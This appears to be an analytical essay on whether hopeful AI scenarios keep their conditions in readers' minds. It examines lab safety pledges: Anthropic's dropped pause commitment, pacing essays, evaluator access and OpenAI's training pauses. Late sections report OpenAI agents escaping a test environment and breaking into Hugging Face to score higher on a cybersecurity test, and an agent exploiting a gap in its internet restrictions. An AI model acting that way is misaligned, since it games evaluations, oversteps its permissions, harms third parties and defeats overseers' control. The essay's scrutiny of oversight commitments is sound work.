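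Later research supports the view that stories in general have a small effect on beliefs. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding beliefs that match it, which would account for about 3% of the variation in those beliefs. In a 2007 experiment with 81 people, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter inserted false claims about the world into a piece of fiction and found that the claims affected beliefs more after two weeks than they did immediately. This would be expected if people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story. The experiment was small, though, and needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

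### Wishes and obstacles

Existential-hope writers want their readers to do something about the future, so it also matters whether a hopeful picture leads to effort. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting success from fantasising about it. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive fantasies about being slim lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. This is a correlation in a very small group, although Oettingen later found similar patterns among graduates looking for work and patients recovering from surgery.

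A 2013 experiment on charity is closer to the case of AI. Heather Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen had participants fantasise about an ideal solution to a crisis, such as a shortage of pain medicine in Sierra Leone. Afterwards, participants were less willing to help if helping would take a lot of money or effort, but not if it would take only a little. Readers who have just enjoyed a picture of a world with aligned AI might similarly become less interested in the work of aligning AI.

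Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person first pictures the wish coming true and then the main obstacle to it in their present life. This increases effort when the person thinks success is likely and reduces it when they don't. In her experiments, people who thought about the obstacle before the wish did not adjust their effort this way.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Guoxia Wang and colleagues found a small to medium benefit (about a third of a standard deviation) for a version that adds a plan such as "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". Publication bias may have inflated this estimate.

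A hopeful scenario followed by its conditions looks a lot like mental contrasting. But the obstacles in Oettingen's studies were usually ones the person could do something about, such as a habit of snacking in the evening, and hardly any reader can solve alignment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), an advocacy paper, points out that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. In its test of messages about AI risk with 1,063 people, jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and extinction had the least. The test didn't measure memory for conditions, but the paper's argument suggests that people will remember "if your local hospital can afford the drugs" for longer than "if researchers align the system".

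### The climate scenario called "business as usual"

Scientists and policymakers, too, can lose track of a scenario's conditions, even when those conditions are written down. Climate scientists have used the RCP8.5 scenario since about 2011 to study very high greenhouse gas emissions. The number is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumes a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, as well as no climate policy.

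In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many researchers, officials and journalists treated the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if people did nothing more. They said it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It would require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, to an amount larger than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought warming of around 3°C was more likely under existing policies than the 5°C or so often associated with RCP8.5.

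Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that RCP8.5 was still useful, because total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the scenario. They also thought it was the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match relied on estimates of emissions from land use, and that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were likely to be well below those in the scenario. Both sides accepted that feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing soil, could cause more warming than emissions alone would suggest. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change noted that recent changes in the energy sector made such high emissions unlikely.

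This dispute was partly about P(C), since Schwalm and his colleagues thought the path in the scenario was a reasonable guide to the next few decades. Someone who agreed with them wasn't forgetting a condition. Readers also aren't solely to blame for the label, because the team that built the scenario had described it as a kind of business-as-usual case. Researchers had a good reason to use the scenario too, since a large change in the climate is easier to detect in a model.

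Still, describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual" hid several of the assumptions. The phrase sounds like something that happens by default, so it gives readers no condition to consider, whereas "no climate policy" gives them one.

### Headlines about AI's benefits

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest relevant experiments on AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential risk, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar.

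Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent evidence that it does. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The corresponding effect on a ten-point scale was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

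The answers from people who read about benefits show very little about whether readers keep conditions in mind. The article plots their ratings next to those of the other groups, but its text estimates only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. In the third study, people rated AI's benefits as more likely than existential catastrophe, but that finding isn't specific to the group that had read about benefits. Even a precise estimate for that group wouldn't settle the question, because the researchers didn't compare benefit headlines with and without a condition or ask anyone to recall what a benefit depended on.

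One of their questions also shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of claim. In the first study, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who thought AI could cure most diseases but probably wouldn't had no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem, and in the later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years.

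### The missing experiment

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two versions of a hopeful scenario about AI, identical except that only one states the condition, such as developers first solving alignment. They would randomly assign people to a version, then question half of each group immediately and the other half after four weeks. Each person would answer only once, because answering early would help them remember.

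Researchers should first ask readers how likely the outcome is, then ask them to say in their own words what it depends on, and only then show them a list of possible conditions. Asking about the conditions first would remind everyone of them.

At the end, people would give three more estimates: the chance that the condition holds, the chance of the outcome if it does, and the chance of the outcome if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 should put the overall chance of the outcome at 0.42. If their estimate at the start was 0.8, they answered as if the condition were almost certain to hold, whether or not they could recall it.

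A third version should contain a vague warning of the same length, such as "experts disagree about the details". Bott and colleagues found that even a meaningless caveat makes scientists seem less confident, so this version is needed to tell whether readers responded to the condition or just to a cautious tone. A fourth could move the condition from the beginning to the end. The sleeper effect suggests that a late condition will fade faster, but mental contrasting works only when the obstacle comes after the wish.

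The test needs a lot of people, because it measures how much one difference changes over time. Let δ be the number of percentage points by which the condition's effect on the estimate shrinks over the four weeks, and let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers. For the two main versions at the two times, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

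people in each of the four groups. If σ is 25 points, detecting a change of 10 points takes 196 people per group, or 784 altogether. Detecting a change of 5 points takes 3,136. If three in ten people failed to come back after four weeks, the researchers would have to start with about 3,800, which is still fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

The results would also suggest what advocates should do. If readers forgot the condition within a month, writers could try making it more memorable or tying it to something readers care about. If readers could still name the condition but thought the outcome as likely as people who had never seen the condition did, making it more memorable wouldn't help much. Advocates would do better to remind readers of the condition when they had a decision to make, as Kelman and Hovland reminded their students who the speaker had been.

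## How can one tell whether a stated condition is meant?

A condition can be uninformative even if the reader remembers it perfectly. Nobody could disagree with "If all goes well, AI will give people a good future", because a future in which all went well is already a good one. The condition assumes that every difficulty has been overcome, so the chance of a good future is just P(C), the chance that the condition holds, and the advocate has said nothing about that chance. "If everything goes right", from Amodei's 2024 essay, comes close to this, although he used it to describe a good future and didn't claim that one was likely.

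Other conditions have only a little content. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed in 2026 that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". thezvi disagreed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, arguing that a moderate effort would probably be too little if superintelligence turns out as he expects. Ball's claim isn't empty, since someone can deny it. But Ball said he meant a collective effort across a whole civilisation, which is a lot of prudence. If things went badly, he could always say that people had not been prudent enough.

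### Four tests

An advocate means a condition if its failure would change what they believe or do. For that to happen, people have to know what counts as failure, notice it, admit it and act on it. This gives four tests, applied here to a company that promises to develop AI only "if it is safe".

| Test | An answer that leaves the promise empty | An answer that gives it content |
|---|---|---|
| Is the condition specific? | "Our models must be safe" | No model escapes its test environment in 1,000 attempts |
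| Can people observe its failure? | The company keeps the results private | Outside evaluators can read the records |
| Who judges it? | The team waiting to launch the product | An auditor who can publish an unfavourable finding |
| What does the advocate do if it fails? | "We take this very seriously" | The company stops training until the model passes |

A promise can look strong on each test and still be weak overall. Let d be the chance that someone notices a failure, a the chance that the judge then admits it, and s the chance that the company then stops. The chance that a failure leads to a stop is

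$$P(\text{stop}\mid\text{failure}) = d\times a\times s$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.2, so the company would stop after only one in five failures. Specific wording makes failures easier to notice and admit, because it leaves less to argue about.

A condition can pass all four tests and still be the wrong one. For example, a company could promise to stop training if its model ever used a rude word, and have an independent auditor check, without making anyone safer. A condition can also be vague but sincere, since researchers don't yet know how to measure alignment well.

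### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The pledge was fairly specific and named a consequence, but Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

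Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on Risk Reports and their external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaces the hard stop, and the company can decide at its own discretion whether to continue. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a failure than before, even though Anthropic has weakened its commitment to act on one.

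One goal on the roadmap was for Anthropic to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, it wanted to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it succeeded in October 2026. The goal was specific and had a target date, but Anthropic chose it, assessed the result itself, and can modify its goals. Setting the date also didn't commit the company to stop if it missed it.

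Anthropic has changed the policy often, and lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since researchers get better at measuring. But a threshold doesn't restrain a company much if the company can move it when a model gets close, though publishing the changes at least lets outsiders object.

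In November, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. So events could still trigger parts of the policy, even without the old pledge to pause.

A dispute in August 2026 shows why it matters who judges the condition. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, quoting their companies' promises to stop and telling them that the moment to do so had come. The promises included Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which it had withdrawn six months earlier, and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if AI reached a "critical" level, until strong safeguards were in place. thezvi, who reprinted the letter, noted that OpenAI had invoked the critical threshold for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, only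 days before. OpenAI had locked the model down and taken extra precautions, but Altman still intended to release it soon, and the company launched it in early September. Sanders thought the condition called for a pause in AI development, while OpenAI evidently thought its precautions were enough, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the disagreement.

### When rivals don't share the condition

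Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause could do harm. It warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Whether this is right depends partly on how rivals respond. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if every company continues, r₁ the risk if one careful company stops alone, and r₀ the risk if its rivals stop too. Let q be the chance that they follow its example. If r₁ is higher than r, as Anthropic fears, then stopping reduces the risk only when

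$$q > \frac{r_1-r}{r_1-r_0}$$

Suppose the risk is 10% if everyone continues, 12% if the careful company stops alone, and 2% if they all stop. Stopping is then safer if the chance that the rivals follow is above 20%. If the careful company is itself adding to the danger, stopping may be safer even if nobody follows.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they cooperated. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the comparison, arguing in remarks quoted by thezvi that the situation is very dangerous and that if one laboratory stops, others can stop more easily. He adds that this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. So Irving and Anthropic could agree that a joint pause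 would be safer and still disagree about r₁ and q.

Critics reply that a condition a company waives under competition was never a condition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Competition is the most obvious reason a pause would be hard, so a pledge that lapses whenever rivals continue applies mainly when it is easy to keep.

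The critics have a good point about the wording. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause only if its rivals did too. That would have been a weaker promise, but people would have known to ask about the rivals. The criticism doesn't show that pausing alone would be safer, and Anthropic did announce the change, so nobody has to discover it during an emergency.

A company's record is also evidence. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's retreats, including the dropped pledge. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Such sacrifices are some evidence that a company would honour a condition. But each man chose his own examples, so neither list shows how often Anthropic puts safety first.

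### Asking everyone to slow down

If a company can't safely stop alone, one answer is to set a condition for everybody. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

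Nobody may build superintelligence until both conditions hold, which is clear, but the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus broad, how to measure public support, or who decides. If nobody can tell whether the conditions hold, the ban stays, whereas a company that had made an equally vague pledge would probably carry on. Andreessen would call this a veto, but someone who thinks that a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay might accept it.

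"Not before" also makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a signatory could consistently oppose superintelligence even after scientists and the public had agreed to it. Most signatories don't build AI, so they are setting a condition on other people's work and give up little by keeping to it now.

Employees of the AI companies asked for something weaker in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. thezvi counts 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter opens with conditional optimism: "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).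 These tools would make it possible to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The request doesn't say what should trigger a slowdown, which probably made it easier to sign. Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who also signed, puts very roughly a 40% chance on an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse. They could easily disagree later about when to use the tools for slowing down. Still, it makes sense to build the tools before arguing about when to use them, since a government that had agreed on a trigger but couldn't slow anyone down would have achieved very little.

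### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

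1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the agreements on pace depend on other companies and governments. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects, the actual slowdown therefore always depends on somebody else. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

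Embedded evaluators make failures easier to see and give someone outside the company a say. They can publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company may remove sensitive information. It may not remove a finding just because it looks bad. However, the evaluators' job is to check and report, and Amodei gave them no power to stop anything.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon promised to admit evaluators too. So one company's example can move another, at least when the step requires fairly little sacrifice. But Alberto writes that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both rejected a slowdown. In October, Anthropic agreed to assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. However, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access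 that employees have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and to be able to block their training or release, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains. This would provide both an outside judge and a consequence, if the tests were specific enough. He also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

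Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

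Whether Anthropic waits until January is easier to check than whether it is "satisfied", because it hasn't said publicly what would satisfy it. It may say more in the policy framework on the pace of development that it plans to publish by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

In the same essay, Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The consequence is clear, but the condition is a change in his own company's beliefs. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be safe, or why he expects Anthropic to find out in time if it can't. The promise would be much stronger if he named a result that would change his mind.

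### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

A company's response to an actual failure is better evidence than a promise. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources into safety.

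It paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause followed several incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In one, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

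Late that month, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this report to the Wall Street Journal. It is the clearest case here of a failed safety standard changing what a company did, since OpenAI had a finished model and a planned release. But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what result was good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it would withhold the next model for a similar result.

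OpenAI says that the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That would make the pause more convincing, because a company that only wanted to look careful would prefer a step that hurt it less. But outsiders can't easily judge how much the pause hurt OpenAI. Earlier that month, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing some training may have relieved that shortage.

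On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories across the industry agree not to pass a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N pieces of text, its average loss and perplexity are

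$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower loss is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which abilities, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

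A limit on perplexity could be very specific, unlike the word "safe". But Pachocki admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from later techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check a score on private code. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Buterin's plan for a temporary cut in computing power at least names the kinds of bodies that would have to sign.
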